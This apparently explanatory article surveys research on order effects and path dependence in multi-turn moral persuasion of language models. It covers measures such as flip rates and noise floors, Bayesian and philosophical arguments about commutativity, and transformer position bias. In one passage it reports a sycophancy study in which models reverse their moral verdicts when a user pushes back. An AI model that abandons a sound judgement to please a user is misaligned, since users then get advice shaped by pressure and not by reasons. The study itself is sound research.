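# Order and Path Dependence in Multi-Turn Persuasion of Language Models

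## What order effects and path dependence are, and how they are measured

A language model can give different advice on the same problem depending on how the conversation reached the final question. An *order effect* is a difference in the answer caused by changing only the sequence of the texts. *Path dependence* is a difference that arises when the conversation reaches the same arguments through different turns, detours or replies. Both matter most for moral and personal questions, where no answer key can show which of two conflicting answers is wrong.

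*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) gives four models a dilemma about a shopper who needs a large number of supplies for a charity event but has a small budget. A dollar store sells cheap goods that come from sweatshops. The argument for buying them is that the charity gets everything it needs, and the argument against is that the money supports unethical labour. Suppose one user gives the argument for buying and then the argument against, and the model advises against buying. Another user describes the same situation and gives the same two arguments in the opposite order, and the model advises buying.

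Order effects in a chat model need a more literal description than the ones we use for people, such as that the last argument was fresher in the mind or that the first had already settled the matter.

### What carries over from one turn to the next

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns input text into output text. They do not change during a conversation. Google Research's *The sleep framework* describes language models as "largely static" after deployment. The input, however, changes with each message. Every time the user sends one, the software gives the model the *transcript*, which is the full text of the conversation so far, including the model's own replies. The model produces its next reply from that transcript.

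Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls the interface "stateless", meaning the developer sends the whole history with every request. OpenAI likewise treats each text generation request as independent and tells developers to pass the earlier messages back in. Both companies offer to store the conversation on their servers, but that mostly changes who keeps the history. OpenAI still bills every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) in the conversation as input each time.

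Any "memory" a model has of how a conversation went is text that it rereads. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, the lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026) compare this to handing the model its notes again and again. The "memory" features of commercial assistants work the same way, since the application saves notes about a user and adds them to the input of later conversations.

The text that the model rereads can include things the user never sees. For example, OpenAI's reasoning models return encrypted records of their reasoning, which a developer can feed back in on the next turn. An application may also replace a long history with a summary, so that the model reads the summary instead of the original turns. Some research systems, which *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) surveys, update parameters while the model is in use, so the transcript would not capture everything they carry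 over from earlier turns.

Experimenters can restart an ordinary chat model from the same point for every trial, because one run does not affect the next. They can delete a turn, swap two messages or run the same conversation a thousand times. Psychologists cannot do this with people, since someone who has been talked out of a view and back into it cannot be returned to their starting point.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) writes p(y | x, c) for the probability that a model gives answer y to question x after context c, and defines a shift as a change from p(y | x, ∅), with no context, to p(y | x, c). There is an order effect if p(y | x, c) differs from p(y | x, c′), where c and c′ contain the same texts in a different sequence. The paper also distinguishes a model's stated belief from its behaviour, which it observes as a choice among available actions.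 A *value position* is the verdict or priority among values that a model states or acts on when values conflict. It can therefore appear in either form, and results for one form may not hold for the other.

### The comparison behind each effect

Each effect corresponds to a pair of conversations that differ in one respect.

| Effect | One conversation | The other conversation | What the two share |
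|---|---|---|---|
| Order effect | For, against, question | Against, for, question | Every user text |
| Path dependence, from splitting | Both arguments in one message, then the question | One argument, a reply, the other argument, a reply, then the question | The arguments and their sequence |
| Path dependence, from a detour | Both arguments, then the question | Both arguments, a stretch of talk about something else, then the question | The arguments and their sequence |
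| Hysteresis | The question alone | An influence, its withdrawal, then the question | The reasons still in force |

An order effect is a *recency effect* if later material has more influence and a *primacy effect* if earlier material does. For example, a model shows recency if it recommends the sweatshop goods more often when the argument for buying them comes last, and primacy if it recommends them more often when that argument comes first. The same model can show recency on some dilemmas and primacy on others, which matters for the choice of measure. Whether a sound reasoner should show either effect is a separate question, but one who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule will, under fairly broad conditions, reach the same conclusion in either order.

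A *single-turn* presentation puts all the arguments in one message, while a *multi-turn* presentation splits them across several, with the model replying in between. These replies add text to the transcript, so a difference in outcome between the two counts as path dependence even when the arguments come in the same order.

Experimenters need to choose detours carefully. A remark about the weather gives no reason to buy or not to buy, so a model whose verdict changes after one has responded to something irrelevant. A detour through a similar case (would the shopper buy stolen goods for the charity?) may well supply a reason, and if the verdict then changes, the experimenter has probably measured the effect of an argument.

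*Hysteresis* is a term from physics, where a piece of iron can stay magnetised after the magnetic field has gone. In a conversation, it means that a position does not return to where it began after someone withdraws or counters the influence that moved it. The shopper might say that the main donor boycotts the store, and two turns later that this was a mix-up. The gap between the verdicts at the start and the end measures how much of the effect remains. Withdrawing a claim in a chat only adds text, so both the claim and the retraction stay in the model's input. Deleting the claim and everything after it would restore the original input, and therefore the original spread of answers, so hysteresis in a chat model can only come from text that is still there.

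### Mean shift, flip rate and noise floor

To compare verdicts one needs numbers. With a forced choice, "buy" can count as 1 and "don't buy" as 0. For open-ended advice, Tennant and colleagues had another model place each reply on a scale from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). Write v(for last) for the average verdict on a dilemma when the argument for the action comes last, and v(against last) for the average when the argument against it does. The *mean shift* over N dilemmas is

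D = (1/N) × Σ [v(for last) − v(against last)].

A positive D indicates recency on average and a negative D primacy. The *flip rate* is the share of dilemmas on which the verdict reverses between the two versions:

F = (number of reversed verdicts) / N.

Neither number can replace the other. If order raises the verdict by 0.4 in half of the dilemmas and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half, D is zero even though order mattered in every dilemma. If order lowers every verdict from 0.9 to 0.6, D is large but no verdict flips.

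The flip rate has a further weakness, which is that models disagree with themselves. A model normally samples its words at random from a probability distribution, so an identical conversation can end differently on a second run. Suppose that a model recommends buying with probability 0.9. Two runs of the same conversation disagree if the first says "buy" and the second doesn't, or the reverse:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

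Two identical runs of a model can reach different verdicts by chance. If the model recommends the action with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is called the *noise floor*. The noise floor is about 2% at p = 0.99, 18% at p = 0.9, and 50% at p = 0.5. So if an experimenter swaps the order of the arguments for a model with p = 0.9 and 18% of verdicts reverse, that is no evidence of an order effect.

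Experimenters often try to remove the noise by setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero, but verdicts can still change between runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran the same evaluations ten times at temperature zero, with models judging other models' answers. The flip rate ranged from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model to between 5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a noise floor borrowed from another model could be wrong by a factor of forty. Averages over items also mislead. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), two judge models reversed about 14% of their verdicts on rerunning, but many of the 29 questions never flipped, while eight questions per judge flipped more than 20% of the time. Both papers study the grading of answers, not moral advice, so their percentages may not carry over, but experimenters surely still need to measure the noise floor for each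 model on the items they use.

The flip rate rises very little when order has a modest but real effect. If a model recommends buying with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.8 in the other, the expected flip rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%. The noise floor is 18% in one order and 32% in the other, or 25% on average, so the ten-point shift raises the flip rate by only one point. In general, for probabilities p and q, the expected flip rate exceeds the average noise floor by (p − q)², which is tiny unless the shift is large.

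The direction of the flips is much more informative. Noise alone should produce flips equally often in both directions, so a consistent lean is harder to attribute to noise. If order has no effect, a model that says "buy" 90% of the time should flip from "buy" to "don't buy" in 9% of pairs and the other way in another 9%. If changing the order lowers that rate to 80%, the figures become 18% and 8%, and the difference between them equals the ten-point shift. Detecting this difference reliably still takes many dilemmas. With 100, the expected split is 18 to 8, and a fair coin tossed 26 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in thirteen. With 400, the expected split is 72 to 32, which a fair coin almost never produces.

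Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, use a noise floor to judge which changes in moral verdicts reflect a real influence. They gave four models 2,939 interpersonal disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and altered the stories without altering the conflict. Trivial edits, such as a changed detail or a deleted sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, while retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. The noise floor averaged 8.3%, so they treat the effect of trivial edits as noise and the effect of point of view as real.

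The second half of that seems right. The first half is less certain, because the average covers very different models. GPT-4.1 had a floor of 3.9% and flipped on 7.3% of the trivial edits. DeepSeek V3 had a floor of 13.4% and flipped on 8.2%, so it apparently flipped less often with trivial edits than with no edit at all. This can happen because the two rates are counted differently. The floor counts every dispute on which three identical runs failed to agree unanimously, whereas the flip rate compares one new run with the majority of those three. If a model gives one of two answers with probability 0.9, three runs fail to agree 27% of the time, but a new run differs from their majority only about 12% of the time. The floor is therefore too high to compare with the flip rate, and GPT-4.1 probably did respond to some of the trivial edits. A noise floor has to be counted in the same way as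 the flip rate it is compared with. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for auditing models that grade answers, at least reports a repeat flip rate next to the flip rate under harmless rewording. In one test of GPT-5.6 Luna, these were 2.3% and 6.0%.

Flip rates also depend on which dilemmas a study uses. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, 54% of verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped when the story changed, compared with 8.9% of verdicts that the other party was at fault. Any model will look less stable on close calls than on easy ones, so flip rates from studies with different dilemmas can't be used to rank models.

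Plain repetition of a fresh question stops being the right baseline once the transcript contains an earlier answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how eleven models respond when a user pushes back. Each test replays a question, an answer already on record, one line from the user and a request to answer again. The control deletes the user's line and keeps every other byte. The effect of the line is then

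Δ = P(flip with the line) − P(flip with the line deleted).

The control has to keep the recorded answer because that answer influences the next one. If it didn't, a model that says "acceptable" 90% of the time would reverse that answer in 10% of replays. On 240 moral vignettes, the models reversed themselves far less often than they would have if the two answers were independent. A floor measured in new conversations would therefore have been too high and hidden part of the effect of the pushback.

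### Counterbalancing, and the number of possible orders

If every test conversation put the argument for buying last, a high rate of "buy" could result from recency or from that argument being better. *Counterbalancing* separates these explanations by putting each text in each position equally often. The strength of an argument then contributes equally to both versions and cancels in the difference D. Each text needs to read naturally in every position. An argument that opens with "on the other hand" sounds odd when it goes first, and a model might respond to the oddness.

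The verdict question needs similar treatment. Huang and Zhang asked both whether the action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, each with the yes/no options in both orders, because pressure from the user shifted the models toward the word "no", whichever verdict it stood for. The question must at least stay identical across the two versions, since 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered stories changed when van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it.

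Two arguments can be presented in two orders, and an experimenter can test both. The number of orders for n arguments is n! (n factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n), which is 6 for three arguments, 120 for five, and 3,628,800 for ten. When there are too many orders to test them all, an experimenter can draw some at random or use a Latin square, a set of n orders in which every argument occupies every position once. Ten orders are then enough to balance position for ten arguments. A Latin square does not necessarily balance which argument comes directly before which, and an argument may well have a different effect right after its own rebuttal.

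A sequence of n arguments can be divided into successive messages in 2^(n−1) ways. Five arguments can be put in 120 orders, and each order can be divided in 16 ways, which gives 1,920 possible routes. Ten arguments give nearly 1.9 billion, and neither count includes routes with detours. Experiments on path dependence test only a few routes, and a model that is stable on those may not be stable on the rest.

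### Scripted and live replies

In a multi-turn test with *live* replies, the model writes its own side of the conversation up to the final question. If it reads the argument for buying first, it may answer that the purchase seems defensible before it reads the argument about sweatshops. In the other order, it may answer the sweatshop argument with a warning before it reads the argument for buying. By the final question, the two transcripts contain the same two arguments in a different order, but also different replies, which the model rereads along with the arguments. If the verdicts differ, the cause may be the order of the arguments, the replies, or both.

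With *scripted* replies, the experimenter inserts the same fixed text after each argument in both versions, so any remaining difference comes from the order of the arguments alone. Anthropic's interface explicitly allows this, since earlier replies in the history need not have come from the model. A bland acknowledgement works best, because a reply with any content would fit one argument and not the other.

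Fixed conversation histories make a test somewhat less realistic. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how models call software functions in conversation, lists its use of fixed histories as a limitation because a model can copy the style of the scripted turns, which may make its later answers look better. *AMemGym* (2026), a benchmark for memory in long conversations, argues for live interaction because a static history does not show how an assistant behaves in conversations it has helped to shape. In a moral conversation, a fixed history might distort the results in either direction. A model that would have taken a firm stand after the first argument has no chance to do so, and therefore has no stand of its own to maintain or abandon later.

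A third design records a live conversation and then edits it. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took completed conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece. They kept the user's messages, replaced all of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, this raised the score by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shortening the transcript could have produced the gain, so on a smaller set they also repeated the word until it matched the length of each original reply. The gain was 0.069 with the short filler and 0.068 with the long one, so the content of the replies did more harm than their length. The tasks were things like code, mathematics and database queries, so these results don't provide a comparable figure for moral dilemmas.

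Replay also removes variation in the user's messages. In the original conversations, a simulated user chose and rephrased the next piece of information based on the model's last reply. Replay keeps the recorded messages fixed, so the result applies only to those messages, and a real user might have reacted differently to an assistant that kept saying "Acknowledged".

Live replies are the right choice for measuring how much the advice a customer gets depends on what they happened to mention first, since the customer will get live replies, while scripted replies are needed to test whether an argument's position matters in itself. Running both designs on the same dilemmas gives a rough estimate of how much of the order effect comes from the model's own replies. The estimate is rough because a reply that entrenches the model's view after one argument may do nothing after the other, so the effect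 of position alone and the effect of the replies may not add up to the total.

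## When the order of arguments should not matter, and when it may

An order effect is a mistake only if the order of the arguments gave the model no reason to answer differently. In the simplest Bayesian case, order gives no such reason. Philosophers have discussed several cases in which it might, but most of them justify a chat model's order effects less than they seem to.

### Why Bayes' rule gives the same answer in either order

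Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3. Each piece of evidence has a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To get the odds after hearing two pieces of evidence A and B (the posterior odds), one multiplies the odds beforehand (the prior odds) by both ratios:

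posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of A × ratio of B.

If the shopper starts out undecided, her odds on the claim that she should buy the cheap goods are 1. The argument for buying, that the charity gets everything it needs, has a ratio of 3, and the argument against, about sweatshop labour, has a ratio of 1/2. Her odds go from 1 to 3 to 1.5 if she hears the charity argument first, and from 1 to 0.5 to 1.5 if she hears the sweatshop argument first. Either way she ends with a probability of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, because multiplication is *commutative*, meaning that it gives the same product in either order.

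Halfway through, the probabilities on the two routes are 0.75 and 0.33. A Bayesian's mid-conversation answers should depend on what has come up so far, and only the final views have to agree.

The two arguments don't have to be independent. Suppose that two arguments against buying rest on the same newspaper report, and that either one alone would halve the odds. Whichever comes second adds nothing, so its ratio is 1 and the total is 1/2 in both orders. In general, one calculates the second ratio on the assumption that the first piece of evidence is already known, and the product is always

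P(A and B | claim true) / P(A and B | claim false),

in which the order doesn't appear.

All of this assumes that the starting point and the total evidence are the same in both cases. According to *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, two ideally rational agents can learn the same evidence and end up further apart than they began. So if two models disagree after reading the same arguments, neither has necessarily broken the rule. Comparing two conversations with one model is a stricter test, because the same weights produce the answers in both.

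Some philosophers doubt that moral claims have probabilities, but the result holds even if they don't. If a verdict comes from adding up the weights of the reasons on each side, the total is the same in any order, as it is with multiplication. Even if the weight of one reason depends on which others are present, the verdict still depends only on which reasons there are, not on their order.

### Kelly's principle and two ways to break it

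The philosophy paper *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (Kelly, 2008) states the requirement without probabilities. Its Commutativity of Evidence Principle holds that, insofar as reasonable belief depends on a person's total evidence, the order in which they acquired that evidence does not affect what it is reasonable for them to believe.

Kelly uses the principle against a kind of dogmatist that he takes from Saul Kripke. The dogmatist believes some claim, infers that any evidence against it must be misleading, and therefore ignores such evidence. This produces the most extreme form of primacy effect. If two equally reliable authorities disagree and the dogmatist has no opinion yet, he will believe whichever he consults first, even if he chose that one because the office was closer to home.

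The same objection applies to the milder policy of giving more credence to studies that fit a well-supported belief. Lord, Ross and Lepper, who ran a 1979 experiment on opinions about capital punishment, thought this policy reasonable. Kelly replies that someone who happens to see the favourable studies first will then discount the unfavourable ones, while someone who sees the unfavourable ones first will discount the favourable ones. A Bayesian can still distrust a study because its result is surprising, but later evidence must then be able to restore trust in that study and reduce trust in the earlier ones.

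Even simple averaging can produce a recency effect. Gardiner (2013), in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, imagines Anna, who is 50% confident that the local cinema is showing a certain film. She meets two friends whose judgement is as good as hers, one 10% confident and the other 90%. If she averages her view with each friend's in that order, her confidence goes from 0.5 to 0.3 and then to 0.6. In the other order, it goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.4. Each round of averaging halves the weight of everything before it, so the last friend counts for half of the result and the first for a quarter. Counting her own view double in each round narrows the gap (0.54 against 0.46) but doesn't eliminate it.

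As a remedy, Gardiner considers averaging all three views at once, which gives 0.5 in either order, but worries that this asks a lot of people, who would have to remember everyone they had consulted and their own original opinion. A chat model can more easily meet at least the first of these demands, because every earlier message is still in its input when it answers. It therefore has less need than Anna for a running average, and the recency effect that a running average produces is harder to justify.

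### When an early view changes the evidence

In the capital punishment experiment, people on both sides read the same mixed set of studies and became more convinced of what they already believed. They examined the studies they disliked more carefully than the others, and the flaws they found were often real.

Kelly argues that this can be legitimate. In his example, Cebes believes that humans have no immortal soul, and Socrates argues that they do. If Cebes rejects the argument simply because he thinks its conclusion is false, he is being dogmatic. But his disbelief might instead make him examine the argument more closely and find an equivocation he would otherwise have missed. He would then be rejecting the argument because of the equivocation, which would be just as good a reason for someone who believed in an immortal soul.

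Prior beliefs can also affect whether a person looks for other explanations. Someone who doubts that the death penalty deters murder, and learns that a state with the penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, will look for another explanation, while someone who believes in deterrence probably won't. Finding a plausible alternative reasonably lowers confidence that deterrence explains the difference, so the two people can be justified in drawing different conclusions from the same statistics.

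Kelly reconciles this with his principle by distinguishing two senses of "evidence". In the narrow sense, evidence is data such as crime figures. In the broad sense, it is everything a person is aware of that bears on what they should believe, including the flaws they have noticed and the alternatives they have thought of. Order can affect what broad evidence a person has, but makes no difference once that evidence is fixed.

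This could justify some path dependence in a chat model. In a live conversation, a model that has just defended the purchase may examine the sweatshop argument more closely and point out that the shopper has no evidence about where the goods were made. That point stays in the transcript, and the model might never have made it if the arguments had come in the other order. If the point is sound, both final verdicts may be reasonable. This justification fails if the model's second reply only restates its first verdict. It is also much weaker when both arguments come in one message, because the model has both before it writes anything and has no earlier verdict to direct its attention to one of them.

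The excuse also holds only until the thinker learns of the bias. Kelly compares the biased thinker to someone whose only informant about a man named Leopold passes on the bad news and withholds the good. It is reasonable for the listener to think badly of Leopold until they learn that the informant is selective, and then they have to correct for it. People who know that they scrutinise unwelcome evidence harder should likewise be less confident in the views this habit has favoured. A developer who has measured the same pattern in a model surely has a similar reason to correct for it.

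### When the order is itself a signal

People who make a case usually choose the order of their arguments. A lawyer may save the decisive point for last, and a friend who wants advice may begin with whatever bothers them most. A listener who knows such habits learns from the order as well as from the arguments. "This speaker gave A and then B" is then different evidence from "this speaker gave B and then A", so Bayes' rule permits different conclusions.

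Listeners rely on conventions of this kind. *Judgement in a Social Context* (Schwarz, 1993) discusses how participants in psychology experiments use irrelevant information because they assume that the experimenter would not have presented it otherwise. *Does Mentioning "Some People" and "Other People" in an Opinion Question* (Yeager and Krosnick) reports eight experiments within national surveys, which found that answers were most valid when the question was direct and the response options followed conversational conventions about order. Models trained on human writing have presumably picked up some of these conventions.

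How far this justifies favoring the last argument depends on the question. If the shopper wants advice that fits her own priorities, and she ends on the argument she finds most convincing, a model that favors it may be correctly inferring what matters to her. If she asks whether it is wrong to buy sweatshop goods, her choice of which argument to put last is much weaker evidence of the right answer.

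The excuse also needs a test, because it can explain opposite results. It could attribute recency to a convention of saving the best for last, or primacy to a convention of putting the most important thing first. In a counterbalanced experiment no speaker has chosen the order, but the model doesn't have that information unless it is in the prompt. An experimenter could add to the prompt that a coin toss decided which argument came first. Any order effect that remained would not be a reasonable response to a speaker's choice.

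### Arguments that need or defeat other arguments

Some arguments make sense only after others. "That report was about a different company" means little to someone who has not yet heard of the report. Gardiner accepts that the order of evidence might matter in special cases where an early piece changes how one should interpret a later one, but sees no such effect in Anna's conversations about the cinema. A person who hears the steps of a proof in the wrong order may also never put them together, and so may have less evidence in Kelly's broad sense.

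For a chat model, this excuses odd replies in the middle of a conversation, before the model has received the missing piece. By the final question, the model has all of the pieces in its input and can connect them in any order that makes sense. Order can still matter if swapping two messages leaves a phrase like "that report" with nothing to refer to, but then the two versions no longer contain the same argument, which is a flaw in the experiment.

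A later fact can also defeat an earlier reason. Reasoning is *defeasible* if its conclusion is reasonable for now but further information could overturn it. Suppose the shopper reads in a newspaper that the store's goods come from sweatshops, and then learns that the newspaper confused the store with another company. The correction removes the force of the report without giving the shopper a reason to buy. Philosophers call this kind of correction an *undercutting defeater*.

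The correction would work just as well if it came first, so this is not a case in which later evidence rightly counts for more. If the shopper already knew that the newspaper had confused the two companies, the report would not change her view when she read it. Suppose that the report alone has a ratio of 1/2, and the report and correction together have a ratio of 1. If she starts from odds of 1 and reads the report first, her odds fall to 0.5 and then return to 1. If she reads the correction first, they stay at 1 throughout. A model should therefore change its verdict when it reads a defeater, and it should reach the same final verdict if the defeater comes before the claim it defeats.

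Order should matter when statements describe a situation that changes. If the shopper says that her budget is $50 and later that it is $500, she probably has $500. If she says them in the reverse order, she probably has $50. A recency effect is fully justified for updated facts and revised instructions, because the order shows which statement is current. But a later moral argument doesn't make an earlier one out of date. The charity still needs supplies after someone mentions sweatshops. A model might have learned from corrections and revised instructions that later text overrides earlier text, and then apply this to arguments, which would explain a recency effect there but not justify it.

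### Uncertain evidence and Jeffrey's rule

Ordinary Bayesian updating treats a piece of evidence as certain once one has learned it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for experiences that leave one unsure, such as a glimpse of something in bad light. Let E be the claim that the goods come from a sweatshop and H the claim that the shopper should buy them. If an experience changes her probability for E to q, Jeffrey's rule sets

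new P(H) = q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | not E).

Suppose that P(H | E) is 0.3 and P(H | not E) is 0.9. The shopper glances twice at a faded label. One glance leaves her 3/4 confident that the goods come from a sweatshop, and the other leaves her 1/3 confident. If each glance sets the value of q, only the second affects her final probability for H, which is 0.7 if that glance left her at 1/3 and 0.45 if it left her at 3/4.

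Several philosophers, including Brian Skyrms and Bas van Fraassen, have treated this as a defect in the rule. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, agrees that order should not matter but denies that the rule makes it matter. Swapping the two values of q does not swap the two glances, because the shopper's confidence after a glance depends on her confidence before it. A glance that lowers her confidence from 3/4 to 1/3 would leave her with a different confidence if it came first.

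A glance can be described by its *Bayes factor*, which is how much it multiplies the odds on E, instead of by the probability it leads to. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* discusses Carl Wagner's theorem that updates commute when each has the same Bayes factor in either order. Suppose one glance multiplies the odds by 3 and the other by 1/2. From even odds, the shopper ends at a probability of 0.6 for E in both orders, as in the earlier example, and at 0.54 for H.

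This removes the order dependence, but Jeffrey's rule doesn't determine what the Bayes factor of a glance should be. A critic can reply that the hard part of the problem is now choosing the inputs. A related dispute is about defeaters. Weisberg argued in 2009 that neither ordinary updating nor Jeffrey's rule lets a later discovery, such as that the shop had tinted lighting, undercut a belief that came directly from experience. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, responds with a new updating rule, while Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, defends Jeffrey's rule.

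None of this does much to excuse order effects in a chat model. The model receives the user's messages as exact text, and both versions of the conversation contain the same text, so nothing corresponds to the faint glimpse. The model may doubt that a claim is true, but it can treat the user's making it as ordinary evidence with a likelihood ratio. If Lange is right about Jeffrey's rule, the same inputs should lead to the same final beliefs, whereas if the rule's critics are right, a model whose answers followed the rule would share its defect.

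### How close language models come

The cleanest tests use data whose order carries no information. Seven heads in ten coin tosses support the same forecast whichever tosses came up heads. Statisticians call such data *exchangeable*, and a Bayesian who treats them as exchangeable makes the same prediction for every ordering.

Language models do not generally pass this test. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept earlier evidence of this, including failures on a related martingale test, and ask how much the failures matter. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. In the simplest task, the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and assigns probabilities to the next symbol, and they compare these probabilities with the exact Bayesian answer.

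Much of the order effect came from the numbers that mark each token's position in the text. The researchers restarted these numbers at the beginning of each example, so that they no longer showed which example came first. Over 16 orderings of each of 64 sets of examples, the variance due to order fell about 21-fold, but the predictions became slightly worse. On a second task, where the first example did carry meaning, the same change raised the average prediction error (log loss) from 0.12 to 0.66. A developer who removed position information from a chat model would lose the useful effects of order along with the arbitrary ones.

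They also trained small models from scratch. Order made no difference beyond rounding error in models without position numbers, but it made some difference with each of four common numbering schemes. The result without position numbers was guaranteed, because nothing else in the design of those models depended on order. Chat models usually compute each token from the tokens before it, so they would keep some information about order even without position numbers.

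The "in expectation" in the title refers to prediction error. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average error from using a single ordering equals the error from averaging the predictions over all orderings, plus a penalty. The penalty is zero only if order makes no difference to the predictions being scored. After 256 symbols, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did only 0.020 bits worse per prediction than the Bayesian answer, and the 14-billion-parameter model did 0.011 bits worse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, averaging over 16 orderings of the worked examples improved the log loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212 but made no detectable difference to accuracy. When the models answered questions from shuffled pieces of evidence, the penalty was about ten times larger for Qwen than for Llama.

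A large order effect can add only a small penalty in bits. Suppose that the correct probability is 0.6, and a model gives 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other. Its average is right, and the penalty is only about 0.03 bits per prediction. But one user hears that the shopper should probably buy the goods, and the other hears that the chances are even. Each user gets only one order, so the correct average doesn't help them. Moral questions also have no next symbol that could show which prediction was better, so this measure of order effects doesn't apply to them directly.

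In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) asked language models to guess the shape of an unknown curve from 20 points, revealed one at a time. After each point, they asked the model for the curve's height at 41 places, in separate prompts, and recorded its confidence. They compared the models with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that maintains a probability distribution over possible curves and updates it by Bayes' rule, so the order of the points does not affect its final distribution. They ran 60 trials in each of five conditions. Three conditions used the same 20 points, with the most informative first, the least informative first, or in random order.

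The Gaussian process reached the same final state from the same points in any order, but the language model's predictions after all 20 points could differ with the order. The language model's confidence fell and then recovered as the points came in. It was lowest earlier in the sequence when the informative points came first, and later when they came last.

Of these results, only the difference in the final state violates commutativity. The timing of the dip can depend on order without violating it, because partway through the sequence a Bayesian's view also depends on what has arrived so far. A temporary loss of confidence can also be rational, since a surprising point can make a good reasoner less sure. The Gaussian process never showed such a dip on the shared points because, with its settings fixed, its uncertainty depends on where the points are and not on their heights. The other two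 conditions inserted a contradictory point in the middle or near the end. Lei and Cooper calculated its value from the points before it, so the evidence differed between those two conditions and they can't serve as a pure test of order.

Each prompt contained the points so far and none of the model's earlier guesses, so its own replies could not have caused the difference. But the models gave numbers without reasoning first, and a model that works through the points before answering may do better. Neither experiment involved arguments, moral or otherwise.

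Commutativity also does not show that a model responds to reasons. A model that always recommended buying, whatever it read, would pass every order test. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested other parts of the Bayesian standard on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Both models became more confident when they received correct evidence for an answer, as they should. But irrelevant evidence, which should have a likelihood ratio of 1, lowered GPT-4o's average stated confidence on science questions from 0.925 to 0.861.

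## Order within a single message

When every argument comes in one message, the model has no earlier answer to stay consistent with, so any order effect has to come from how it processes text in different positions, including what it learned in training about position.

### Why position can matter to a transformer

Nearly all current chat models are *transformers*, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each token starts as a list of numbers representing only that token. In every layer, an operation called *attention* mixes information from other tokens into each list, weighting some tokens more than others. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token.

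In a chat model, the *causal mask* lets each token's representation depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the shopper gives the argument for buying first, that argument affects the model's representation of the sweatshop argument, but not the reverse.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analyzed what happens when many layers repeat this mixing. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each gives equal weight to itself and every token before it. After one layer, the third token is an even mixture of all three, the second is half first token, and the first is unchanged. When the third token mixes again in the next layer, it becomes 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. One layer later, the first token's share is 79%. Wu and colleagues prove that with attention alone, this share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows,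 regardless of the text's content.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a formula for long texts under the same equal-weight assumption. If x is a position in the text, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end, its influence after H layers is

ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

Before any training, every position has the same influence in a model with one layer. In a model with two layers, the first tenth of the text has 33% of the influence and the first half has 85%.

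Real models don't collapse onto their first token, partly because each layer adds its result to the token's existing list of numbers instead of replacing it, which preserves some of the token's own content. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) accounts for these additions, called *residual connections*, and finds that collapse is not inevitable when they are included. At realistic depths, the predicted influence is often U-shaped, with the beginning and end of the text counting for more than the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, these predictions were closer to the measured influence, with about 85% less error than predictions from attention alone.

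The pull toward the end also comes from *position encodings*, which give the model information about where each token stands. In a simple version, attention to another token shrinks by a factor of e^(−m) for every token of distance. A more popular version, rotary encoding, can have a similar but much gentler effect. Wu and colleagues show that with the simple version, the influence on a token after t layers peaks at a distance of roughly

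t / (e^m − 1)

tokens before it. With m = 0.1, the peak is 95 tokens back after 10 layers and 380 tokens back after 40. A stronger encoding moves the peak closer, and more layers move it toward the beginning.

Training can then strengthen either habit. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find the label of an item in a list of eight. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere, deeper networks still did better on early answers. When the answer was always first or last, networks with position encodings became good at both ends and worse in the middle, while networks with only a causal mask learned to favour the beginning. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* illustrates the U-shape with a lawyer using an AI assistant to find a phrase in a 30-page affidavit. The assistant is more likely to find the phrase if it is on the first or last pages.

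This doesn't explain why training on ordinary text would produce the same pattern, since ordinary text doesn't always put the answer at one end. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, suggest that the pattern comes from what models have to retrieve. They trained GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models from scratch on lists of 64 words. Models that had to repeat the whole list, in any order, tended to start from its beginning. Models that had to repeat only the last few words showed recency. When trained on both tasks, the GPT-2 models developed the U-shape, while Llama recalled almost everything but tended to start from either end.

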